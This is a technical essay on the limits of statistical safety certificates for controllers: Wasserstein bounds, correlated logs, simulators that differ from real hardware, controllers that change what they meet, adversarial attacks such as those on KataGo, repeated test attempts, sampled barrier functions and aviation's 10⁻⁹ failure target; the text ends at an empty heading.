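Total variation gives no limit at all on a cost without a maximum, because 1% of runs can then raise the mean by any amount. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a controller's cost changes by at most G(θ) per unit of distance between two scenarios, a shift of κ raises its mean cost by at most κG(θ). They add this penalty to a PAC-Bayes bound. With confidence 1−δ, for every deployment distribution within κ of the sampling distribution,

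> E_ρ[L(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ) + κG(θ)] + √(2E_ρ[σ(θ)²](KL(ρ‖π) + ln(N/δ))/(N−1)).

Here L is the mean cost in deployment, and σ(θ) measures how much the cost varies between scenarios. If the plant is linear with known dynamics and the loss is the square root of the quadratic cost, G(θ) is the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies a disturbance sequence. The small-gain theorem uses the same kind of quantity. A controller that minimises this bound therefore gives up some average performance for a lower gain.

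Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a double integrator over ten steps, with δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.08. They then shifted the mean of the disturbances. The ordinary bound, with κ = 0, was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost on the shifted data. However, they chose a shift inside the radius, where the theorem already applied.

The theorem does not determine κ, so in practice someone has to choose it from knowledge of the plant's surroundings. The value of 0.08 in this example is generous, since a whole disturbance sequence, including the initial state, typically has a length of about 0.09. Data are little help in choosing κ when a scenario has 22 components, as here, because halving the error in an estimated Wasserstein distance can take about four million times as many samples. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual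 Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which uses the same distance for parked electric cars that serve as a battery, notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some link between the two distributions.

The penalty also doesn't carry over directly to failure probabilities, because failure jumps from 0 to 1 at the safety limit. An engineer can get round this by counting near misses. If f(θ, q) is the safety function from the first section and changes by at most G per unit of distance, then for any margin m > 0,

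> R_D ≤ Pr_P(f > −m) + κG/m.

For the slipped factory tolerance, κ is 0.0046 and the best choice of m gives 11%, far worse than the 1.2% from total variation. The Wasserstein version is more useful for average costs than for rare failures.

### Windows cut from one log

The probability that a controller with true risk R passes all N scenarios is (1−R)ᴺ only if the scenarios are independent. Hoeffding's proof also uses independence to write the mean of an exponential as a product of N factors.

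Suppose a team flies a drone ten times, each time in different wind, and cuts each log into 100 windows. In one kind of wind, which occurs on a tenth of all flights, the controller fails in every window. The true risk is 10%, but there is a 35% chance that none of the ten flights meets this wind. If that happens, the team has 1,000 windows without a failure, and the formula for independent scenarios gives R ≤ 0.3%. But the real sample size is ten flights, which only supports a bound of 26% on the probability that a new flight contains a failure.

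Repeated tests of a single device have the same weakness. A scalar plant with Δ = 0.75 will settle in all of 1,000 runs, but those runs provide no evidence about a plant with Δ = 0.805. Hardware also changes during testing. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) notes from earlier studies of a low-cost robot arm that servo offsets differ between arms, and that one test site reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation. A thousand trials on one such arm sample only one set of offsets, and the later trials come from a different distribution than the earlier ones.

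The certificate still holds when the steps within a run are dependent, provided the whole run counts as one scenario. Herceg and Antunes treat each disturbance sequence as a single sample and allow any correlation between its steps. Some other theorems are stricter. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes independent noise at every step, which rules out a gust that lasts several seconds.

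The fix is to treat each independent unit, such as a flight or a device, as one sample and to collect more of them. Sometimes leaving gaps between windows is enough. If each window lasts ten seconds and the influence of a gust fades within a minute, the engineer can keep about one window in seven. But the payload and the air temperature affect the whole flight, so gaps within a log don't remove their influence.

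### A certificate from simulation concerns the simulator

A random number generator supplies independent scenarios at almost no cost, which makes simulation attractive for certification. But a simulated test counts simulated failures. Imagine running every scenario both on the real plant and in the simulator. The simulator either reproduces a real failure or misses it, so

> R_real ≤ R_sim + Pr(the real run fails and the simulated run succeeds).

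The N simulated runs bound only the first term.

The second term can be large. Hickok built a digital copy of a real robot arm and its surroundings, then ran five policies with identical weights in both, on tasks such as placing a named object next to another. The simulation overestimated the success of every policy, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 simulated runs is only 1.2 points at 95% confidence. A million runs would cut that margin to 0.12 points but would not reduce the overestimate.

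A simulator can also be too pessimistic, which makes the certificate valid but overly conservative. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. Another succeeded in 40% of real trials and no simulated ones. Without real trials, the engineer can't tell whether a simulator is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Developers of robot simulators mostly care about whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) states this priority explicitly. Hickok's simulation ranked all five policies in the same order as the real arm did, despite the gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a learned simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.989 with real results across eight policies. But a simulator that halved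 every failure rate would also rank policies perfectly, and every certificate from it could be wrong by a factor of two. Even good rankings may not carry over to a new setup. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which an established simulator agreed only weakly with the real ranking.

One repair is to correct the simulation with a few real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n scenarios both ways and many more in simulation only. Their estimate is

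> average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

The second part removes the simulator's bias, and the resulting confidence interval is valid however poor the simulator is. Its width depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation c, and the number of simulations is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is about 2(1−c) times what the same real trials would give alone. The simulator therefore helps only if c is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. In another test, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation did not help.

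The saving in real runs disappears when failures are rare. If n paired runs all succeed in the simulator and on the real plant, the probability that the real plant fails where the simulator doesn't could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The n real runs alone would have given the same bound.

Alternatively, engineers can account for the simulator's errors in the test itself. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures how far hardware departs from the simulator, adds an uncertainty of that size to the model and tests the controller in the modified simulator. The formula for a failure-free test then limits the probability that a safety score will fall below the lowest one observed. The controllers then succeeded in every hardware demonstration, on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The added uncertainty makes the controller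 more cautious, and the method assumes that the measured gap also covers situations outside the measurements.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the measured gap to the entire state space with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the dynamics can change between sampled points. If that constant is too low, the guarantee can fail between samples.

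Some such assumption is unavoidable. Vignola and colleagues, whose method trains a controller on a plant with unknown dynamics, note that no controller can count as safe without structural assumptions about the plant. They require a number B that limits how far the real dynamics depart from the starting model. Their method draws M models at random and demands safety in each of them, so that with high confidence at least one is close to the real plant. For d state variables, the theorem needs

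> M ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ grows as the required closeness tightens. With d = 4, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 490,000 models for B = 2 and 11 billion for B = 3. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

### When the controller changes what it meets

The definition of true risk uses the same distribution of scenarios for every controller. This is reasonable for wind and sensor noise, but wrong for anything the controller influences, including the states recorded in a log.

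A plant follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with an actuator limited to |u| ≤ 1 and a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.25. The old controller, u = −1.5x, cancels the deviation at every step, so its logs contain only states with |x| ≤ 0.25. A new controller, u = −0.6x, saves energy and must keep |x| ≤ 1. An engineer tests it for one step from each logged state, and |x| never exceeds 0.475, so all the checks pass. In operation, starting from x = 0, five steps with w = 0.25 take the state past 1. After 14 such steps, it exceeds 2, and the actuator can no longer bring it back.

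The safest fix is to take from the log only what no controller can influence, here the sequence w, and use it to simulate the new closed loop. The result then depends again on whether the simulator is accurate. If the old controller chose its actions partly at random, the engineer can instead reweight the logged runs towards those that the new controller would have produced. The number of logged runs needed grows quickly with the length of the run. If the old controller chose the new controller's action half the time at each step, only about one logged run in a million matches the new controller for 20 steps in a row.

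Fresh runs under the new controller avoid both difficulties, but each change to the controller requires another set. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) assumes that sampled trajectories are representative of deployment under the same policy, and describes this assumption as "trivial". The assumption is mild only as long as the policy stays the same and its surroundings don't react to it. The paper's method then retrains the policy on states near the edge of the certified region, and the retrained policy needs new trajectories.

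People may also change their behaviour in response to the controller. Drivers who learn that an automated car always gives way may start to cut in, and a certificate issued before then doesn't cover the new traffic. *Beyond Rational Illusion* studies a similar problem in classification, where people adjust their data to suit the model that classifies them, so the deployment distribution depends on the model. A classifier that is optimal for the assumed distribution can have a risk up to 2τ higher than the lowest possible risk on the actual distribution, where τ is the distance between the two distributions.

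A staged release can deal with slow adaptation. The operator releases the controller to a few users, waits for other people's behaviour to settle, then samples again and issues a new certificate. But early users bear the unmeasured risk, and the behaviour may never settle.

### When someone looks for the failure

A risk bound limits how often the controller fails when scenarios are drawn at random. An opponent who can choose the scenario needs only one that causes a failure, so a true risk of one in a million can become a failure rate of 100%.

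A certified controller's failures can still be easy to find. At R = 0.1%, random sampling finds one after 1,000 simulated runs on average, and an attacker with a copy of the controller can run those simulations as easily as the engineer can.

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network solely to beat it. They could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

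The adversary loses even to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Testing KataGo against ever stronger opponents would probably not have revealed this weakness. If KataGo had won all of 1,000 games against randomly drawn professionals, a certificate of R ≤ 0.3% would have been correct for opponents of that kind but would not have applied to the adversary.

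KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. The retrained network defended well against the original adversary, but new ones beat it:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
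| Training on known attacks (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended network. The third defence replaced the network with one that had a different architecture, which also lost to the same kind of attack. The defences had some effect, since the attacks became less reliable when KataGo searched more deeply, but none of them closed the gap between average and worst-case play.

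Go differs from most control problems because an opponent chooses half of the moves, while disturbances such as the wind on a drone are not chosen to cause failure. Go is a closer comparison for controllers that share a road or a power grid with people who may profit from a failure. In simulations by Donti and colleagues, networks that performed well on average became unstable on three of five systems when the disturbance was chosen to make them perform badly.

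A worst-case guarantee covers an opponent directly if everything the opponent can do lies in the uncertainty set, but it has the conservatism and limits of scale described earlier. In principle, engineers could also certify a controller against a population of attackers by treating each newly trained adversary as one scenario. For Go, this would take too much computing. Tseng and colleagues needed about 500 days on one graphics processor to train an adversary that won over 60% of its games against the network with nine rounds of retraining. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such adversaries would succeed, engineers would have to train about 300 without a success. That would take 150,000 processor-days, roughly ten times the computing used to train KataGo itself, and the bound would cover only attackers trained with the same method and amount of computing.

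Keeping a system secret gives it limited protection from attack. The attack on KataGo also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

### Certificates picked from many attempts

The confidence level applies to a single certificate computed from a single dataset. A controller with a true risk slightly above 1% passes all 299 independent scenarios about 5% of the time, and then receives a false certificate of R ≤ 1%. If a team retests that controller with fresh scenarios after every failed test, it has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts.

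By the union bound, r attempts at level δ produce a false certificate with probability at most rδ. A team that plans 20 attempts and wants 95% confidence overall must run each at δ = 0.25%, which raises the number of scenarios per attempt from 299 to 597. The relative increase is smaller at stricter levels. With δ = 10⁻⁶ overall, allowing 1,000 attempts instead of one raises the number from 1,375 to 2,062.

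The permitted error need not be split equally. One version of Badithela and colleagues' method also computes an interval from the real trials alone, in case the simulator is bad. It gives three quarters of the permitted error to the combined estimate and one quarter to the real-trial interval. In Hoeffding's formula at 95% confidence, such a split would widen the first margin by about 5% and the second by about 21%.

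Many repeat attempts at a certificate are easy to overlook. An engineer who keeps testing until 299 runs in a row succeed will eventually get them, after about 1,900 runs on average for a controller that fails in 1% of runs. Discarding a failed run as a sensor fault has a similar effect if nobody checks the successful runs for the same fault. So does relaxing the safety limit after seeing the results. If the team repairs the controller after a failure and repeats the test on the same scenarios, those scenarios have become training data.

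A team that wants to check the results during testing can divide the allowed error probability δ among the looks in advance. If the k-th look uses δ/(k(k+1)), the total is at most δ however many looks there are. At 95% overall confidence, a test with no failures by the tenth look needs about 2.6 times as many scenarios as a single planned test with the same bound.

The number of attempts is hardest to track when different organisations make them. If 20 suppliers each test one controller with a risk just above 1%, about one will pass on average, without breaking any rule. A buyer who sees only the successful test doesn't know how many tests were run and can't correct for that number, unless every supplier has to register a test before running it.

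## Certificates checked at sampled states

The certificates in the last three sections mostly bound how often a run fails, so each scenario is a whole run. Engineers can apply the same theory to a certificate function, which worst-case proofs also use. They check the function's conditions at a random sample of states instead of proving them at every state, which avoids the cell-by-cell proofs that become impractical beyond a few dimensions. But the resulting bound applies to states rather than runs, and even if the set of bad states is tiny, every run can pass through it and fail.

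### Conditions that must hold everywhere

A *barrier function* B does for safety what a Lyapunov function does for stability. For a closed loop x(t+1) = F(x(t)), it has to satisfy

> B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
>
> B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
>
> B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state.

A run starts with B at or below zero and no step can raise B, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The argument applies the third condition at every state the run reaches, so it fails if B can rise at even one of them.

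To find B with a scenario program, the engineer writes it as θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x), with fixed functions φ and adjustable weights θ. At any one state, each condition is a linear inequality in θ, so N sampled states give a linear program, which solvers can handle even with a million states. The scenario bound applies with d as the number of weights. With d = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 128,000 sampled states are enough for ε = 0.1%, regardless of the number of state variables in the plant.

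In this bound, ε limits the probability that a newly sampled state violates the conditions. If the engineer samples states uniformly, ε also limits the fraction of the state space, by volume, where the conditions fail.

### A band that every run must cross

Suppose a state x should move continuously from 1 to 0. The natural Lyapunov function is V(x) = x, which requires a negative velocity at every x between 0 and 1. The controller produces a velocity of −1 everywhere except in the band from 0.500 to 0.501, where the velocity is zero or positive. A uniformly sampled state has a 0.1% chance of falling in this band, but every run from 1 to 0 has to cross it.

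A sample of 1,000 states misses the band with probability 37%. If it does, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the condition fails in at most 0.3% of states, which is true. Yet every run from x = 1 gets stuck at 0.501, as a single simulated run would have shown.

The volume of the violating set can also overstate the failure rate. The violating states may lie where no run goes, or V may rise slightly inside the band while runs still pass through it safely. The volume therefore doesn't determine the failure rate.

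In discrete time, a run can jump over the band. If runs start at a random point between 0.99 and 1 and move down by 0.01 per step, only 10% of them land in it. In general, for a violating set D and runs of T steps,

> Pr(a run visits D) ≤ T × Pr(a randomly chosen step of a random run lies in D),

because the right-hand side is the average number of visits. In this example it is 100 × 0.1%, which is exactly 10%. The volume of D gives the right answer only because the runs spread their steps evenly over the interval. Real runs usually concentrate in a small part of the state space.

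An engineer can allow for this by simulating N independent runs and sampling one random step from each. The bound ε then covers the states that runs visit, but the engineer must still multiply it by the number of steps, T, to bound the risk over a whole run. To limit the risk of a 1,000-step run to 1%, ε has to be 0.001%.

### Verified bounds and sampled states on the same plants

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, trained neural certificates in both ways. Their plants follow stochastic differential equations, in which random noise acts at every instant. With one state variable, such an equation reads

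> dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw,

where f is the average velocity under the controller, w is the noise and g scales it. The plant has to reach a goal set without first entering an unsafe set, and the probability that it succeeds is the *reach-avoid probability*.

The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and is at least β at the unsafe states. Outside the goal and unsafe sets, its expected rate of change must be negative:

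> f V′ + ½ g² V″ < 0.

V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so by an extension of Markov's inequality it reaches β with probability at most 1/β. The reach-avoid probability is therefore at least 1 − 1/β, or 95% for β = 20. The guarantee is probabilistic because of the noise, but the proof requires the conditions to hold at every state.

During training, the first method divides the state space into cells and bounds V and its expected rate of change in each. Wei and colleagues did this with their boxes after training. The training loss adds up the worst violations that these bounds allow, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere. To limit the number of cells, the method splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

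The second method first trains V on samples in the usual way and then freezes all layers except the last. V and its expected rate of change are both linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can refit those weights to maximise β subject to the conditions at the sampled states. Without this refitting, in every test at least one sampled state violated a condition.

The table compares the two methods for given controllers. The scenario version used a million states and δ = 10⁻⁹. In geometric Brownian motion, the noise strength is proportional to the state.

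| Plant | State variables | Verified: time | Verified: cells | Verified: reach-avoid probability | Scenario: time | Scenario: conditional probability | Scenario: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7 min | 9,227 | 95% | 30 s | 99.7% | 0.0056% |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 14 s | 607 | 95% | 92 s | 99.9991% | 0.013% |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 11 min | 7,319 | 95% | 93 s | 99.991% | 0.013% |
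| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 71 min | 61,228 | 95% | 31 s | 99.991% | 0.0056% |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 32 h | 342,208 | 95% | 31 s | 99.9% | 0.0056% |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 10 | not run | – | – | 94 s | 99.9994% | 0.013% |

Adding a fifth state variable made the verified method 27 times slower. It still handled more state variables than an earlier verification method, which ran out of memory with three. The scenario version's time and ε depend on the width of the last hidden layer, which had 16 units in three of the tests and 64 in the others. With 100,000 sampled states instead of a million, the scenario version took at most ten seconds, but ε was ten times as large.

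The two columns of probabilities are not comparable. Kong and colleagues chose 95% as a target and proved it. The scenario figures hold only if the conditions are also satisfied in the violating set D, and the bound does not establish that they are. If V rises on average in D, a run can leave D with a higher value of V than it had on entry, and the argument for 1/β fails. Kong and colleagues state this condition and call the sampled guarantee the weaker of the two. The 99.9994% for ten state variables is therefore not a lower bound on the chance of success.

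In ten dimensions, a cube that fills only 0.013% of the domain is 41% as wide as the domain. The domain in this test is 200 units wide, so such a cube would be about 80 units wide, compared with 10 for the starting box and 50 for the goal box. Kong and colleagues drew 10% of the samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe sets to cover these important regions. The starting box was therefore well covered, although it fills only about 10⁻¹³ of the volume. But the other 70% of the samples had to cover the rest of the domain, including the states between the two boxes, which every run has to cross. A cube of violating states about 80 units wide could lie across that path. The controller in this easy example pulls every state towards the origin, so a real failure there is unlikely, but the scenario bound doesn't exclude one.

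Verified bounds can also be used to train the controller, because the controller affects the loss only through the expected rate of change of V. Kong and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate together for four plants and proved a reach-avoid probability of 95% for each. This took five minutes for the pendulum and almost 23 hours for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, which had to change from near-hover to forward flight. Every simulated run of all four plants succeeded. The scenario program can't adjust the controller this way, because the problem would no longer be convex.

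### Sampling whole runs

The most direct remedy is to make each scenario a run again while still learning a certificate function. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, do this for runs of T steps. Their barrier function V is at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. Both conditions concern only the shape of V, so enforcing them requires no data about the plant. The remaining condition applies along each run:

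> V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) < (1/T) × (lowest V at an unsafe state − highest V at a starting state).

V may therefore rise a little at each step of a run with a fixed length. If V is at most 0 at the starting states and at least 5 at the unsafe ones, a 100-step run can't reach an unsafe state as long as V rises by less than 0.05 per step.

A run that meets this condition at every step is safe, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most the probability that a new run violates the condition. Scenario theory bounds the latter. In the example with the band, every sampled run from 1 would have exposed the fault.

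V can be a neural network, so the convex bound doesn't apply. Rickard and colleagues instead use an algorithm inspired by Pick-to-Learn to count the runs that determined the result. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the worst run in a short list. Another run joins the list only if its loss is at least as high as that run's and its gradient would push the weights in a different general direction. If some runs still violate the conditions at the end, the algorithm discards the listed runs and starts again with the others, and the discarded runs count towards the total.

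The count depends on how hard the task is, not directly on the number of state variables. Runs that pass close to the unsafe set make V harder to fit and tend to raise the count.

An engineer who wants only a risk bound doesn't need V. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that one can check the sampled runs for safety directly. If all of them are safe, the formula for a failure-free test gives a tighter bound, because no runs have to be counted. Direct checking also never rejects a safe run just because V fits it badly. Rickard and colleagues want V mainly as a step towards designing controllers, which they leave to future work.

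### Certifying one step and compounding the risk

Another remedy is to bound the risk of a single step from every state at once and then extend the bound to the whole run. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, do this for plants x(t+1) = F(x(t), d(t)) with known dynamics F. The disturbances d(t) are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Their barrier function h has the opposite sign from B above. It satisfies

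> h(x) ≤ 0 outside the safe set,
>
> h(F(x, d)) ≥ γ h(x) for every x in the safe set, with γ between 0 and 1.

Let S be the part of the safe set where h is positive. From any state in S, the next value of h is also positive, so the run stays in S.

Wu and colleagues sample M disturbances and require the second condition to hold at all states for each one. In their examples F and h are polynomials, so a solver can prove the inequality for all states at once by writing an expression as a sum of squares. A scenario is then one disturbance, and it counts as a violation if it breaks the condition at any state. If h is linear in its m coefficients, the usual scenario bound, M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), limits the probability of a violation to ε.

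Any other disturbance keeps every state of S inside S. A run therefore stays safe for k steps if all its k disturbances are of this harmless kind, which gives

> Pr(safe for k steps) ≥ (1−ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 1%, the bound is 95% for five steps but only 37% for 100 steps. Certifying 99% over 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.01%. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two state variables, with δ = 0.001, this smaller ε raises the number of sampled disturbances from about 4,400 to about 440,000.

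In the first example, a worst-case version of the program certified 45% of the safe set, and the sampled version certified 65% with ε = 1%. The worst-case version had to cover disturbances up to ±0.6, more than six standard deviations from the mean. The sampled version took 463 seconds to compute, compared with 4 for the worst-case version. In a predator-prey model, the worst-case version found no region, while the sampled one certified 73% of the safe set with ε = 10%. At that level, however, the guarantee for five steps is only 59%. For a model of a jet engine, neither version found a region, even when the sampled one allowed ε = 99%.

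A second kind of barrier function limits the average change instead. It is never negative in the safe set and at least 1 outside, and its expected value rises by at most λ per step. Markov's inequality then gives

> Pr(safe for k steps) ≥ 1 − h(x) − kλ.

If the disturbance distribution is unknown, the engineer can replace the expected value with a sample average plus an allowance for error. In the first example, this raised λ from 0.0007 to 0.0107, almost entirely because of the allowance of 0.01. But for nonlinear plants, the guarantee covers only one step. Its confidence level applies to each state separately, and a dataset that gives a correct bound at one state may give a false one at another. The states a run will visit aren't known in advance, so compounding the guarantee over several steps requires a bound that holds at all of them simultaneously. Wu and colleagues derive such a bound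 for piecewise-linear plants with additive disturbances, where the sampling error is the same at every state.

A year earlier, the group had dealt with plants whose dynamics are unknown too. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), each scenario is a random state paired with a random disturbance. With

> N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

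pairs, an accepted certificate means that from at least a share 1−α₁ of the states, the next step is safe with probability at least 1−α₂. The scenario bound first limits the violation probability over all pairs to α₁α₂. By Markov's inequality, at most a share α₁ of the states can then have a violation probability above α₂.

With α₁ and α₂ both at 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the method needs 15,053 pairs for two state variables and 114,253 for seven. The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables, but in these tests the number of coefficients m doubles with each added variable. The program can always set its barrier function to zero throughout the safe set, so it accepts exactly when none of the sampled next states leaves that set. Counting those exits directly gives the same guarantee from 5,520 pairs if there are no exits among them, for any number of state variables.

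The 2025 paper suggests applying the one-step guarantee again at each step. This works only while the run stays in covered states, and the certificate can't be used to tell which states those are. The uncovered 5% could form a band that every run has to cross. The formula (1−ε)ᵏ therefore doesn't apply to this method, though it does apply to the 2026 method, whose condition holds at every state.

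Guarantees with several layers of probability are easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues corrected an earlier theorem whose proof used the same samples in two layers that should have been independent. In 2026 they questioned a step in several other papers, where a bound for one fixed function was applied to a function chosen using the data.

### Extending sampled checks to every state

The remaining remedy uses a Lipschitz constant. If the condition is c(x) ≤ 0 and c changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a value of at most −η at a sampled state guarantees that the condition holds within a distance η/L of that state. When these neighbourhoods cover the whole state space, the sampled checks together give a worst-case proof.

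In the example with the band, c is the velocity. Suppose the engineer knows that L is at most 10 and measures a velocity of −1 at the midpoints of 100 equal intervals. Every state is within 0.005 of a measured point, so the velocity is at most −0.95 everywhere and no band can exist. A band between two measured points would require the velocity to rise from −1 to 0 over less than 0.005, so L would have to be above 200.

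The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A spacing of 0.01 needs 100 points in one dimension and 100⁶ = 10¹² in six. At a million checks per second, checking them all would take almost 12 days with six state variables and over 300 years with eight. Random sampling needs even more points, about 31 trillion to hit each of 10¹² cells at least once with 95% confidence.

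A scenario bound doesn't avoid this growth. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions, and the sampled program enforces c ≤ −η. If this stricter condition fails on at most a share ε of the volume, the failing set can't contain a cube with sides longer than ε^(1/n). Every state therefore has a neighbour, no further than that along any axis, where the condition holds. With distance measured along the axes in this way, c ≤ 0 holds everywhere if

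> η ≥ L ε^(1/n).

For ε = 0.01%, the distance ε^(1/n) is 0.0001 in one dimension but 0.22 in six. Reducing it to 0.01 in six dimensions requires ε = 10⁻¹², which takes tens of trillions of samples. Rickard and colleagues cite this exponential growth and the need to know L as reasons for learning from whole runs.

A verified method uses far fewer cells because it splits only those that need it. Kong and colleagues needed 342,208 cells for their plant with five state variables, while a uniform grid with 100 points per axis would have had 10¹⁰. But calculating those bounds requires the plant's equations, and the Lipschitz approach is meant for cases where the engineer can only take measurements.

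In those cases L is hard to obtain. If all the sampled velocities are −1, the steepest slope between any two of them is zero, and an engineer who estimated L from these samples would get a false proof that the band doesn't exist. L has to come from separate knowledge of the plant and the controller. A cautiously high value requires more samples, since doubling L halves the permitted spacing.

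## Rare failures and repeated use

Most of the certificates described so far allow a failure every few thousand runs, or more often. An airliner's controller must fail far less often than that, and any controller in daily use runs many times, so a rare failure has many chances to occur.

### How many runs a low risk requires

The engineer can certify R ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ after about ln(1/δ)/ε scenarios without a failure. For ε = 10⁻⁹, this is 3 billion scenarios at 95% confidence and 14 billion at δ = 10⁻⁶. A single failure raises the number needed for 95% confidence to 4.7 billion. At δ = 10⁻⁶, reducing Hoeffding's margin to 10⁻³ takes 7 million scenarios, and reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would take about 7 × 10¹⁸. Lin and Bansal's 3.7 million simulated car runs are among the largest tests described above. If none of them had ended in a collision, they would have supported a bound of 8 × 10⁻⁷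 at 95% confidence.

The acceptable risk per run, R, depends on how often the controller will run. At R = 0.1%, 1,000 independent runs contain at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping this probability below 1% requires an R of about 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 failure-free scenarios to certify at 95% confidence.

Runs of the same device are often not independent. Suppose R is 0.1% because one device in 1,000 has a faulty motor and fails every time. A buyer who runs one device 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an operator who runs 1,000 devices once each has a 63% chance. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures depend on one another can still use the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one failure in n runs to at most nR, or 1% for 1,000 runs at R = 10⁻⁵.

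### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, but the binding US rule for large aeroplanes, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), contains no such number. The rule, in force since September 2024, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. It is extremely improbable if it is "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life" of all aeroplanes of that type.

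The number comes from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which translates the phrase into an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. A calculated value up to three times as high can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The circular does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. According to the circular, a purely quantitative analysis is generally insufficient because the calculation is itself uncertain.

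Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the target to the accident record of the 1970s, when about four accidents occurred per million flight hours and roughly a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. Regulators set a goal of less than one system-related accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 failure conditions could cause a fatal accident, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

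The circular also has weaker targets for less severe failures. A "major" condition significantly reduces safety margins, and a "hazardous" one may kill or seriously injure a small number of people. The table gives the failure-free test time that would be needed to show that each target is met if testing were the only evidence.

| Severity | Target per flight hour | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
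|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1.4 million |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 140 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 14 billion |

The strictest target, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time. If it flew them all without a failure, we could conclude only that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at 95% confidence, so even the fleet's entire working life would be too short to confirm that it had met the target.

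### The case against testing alone

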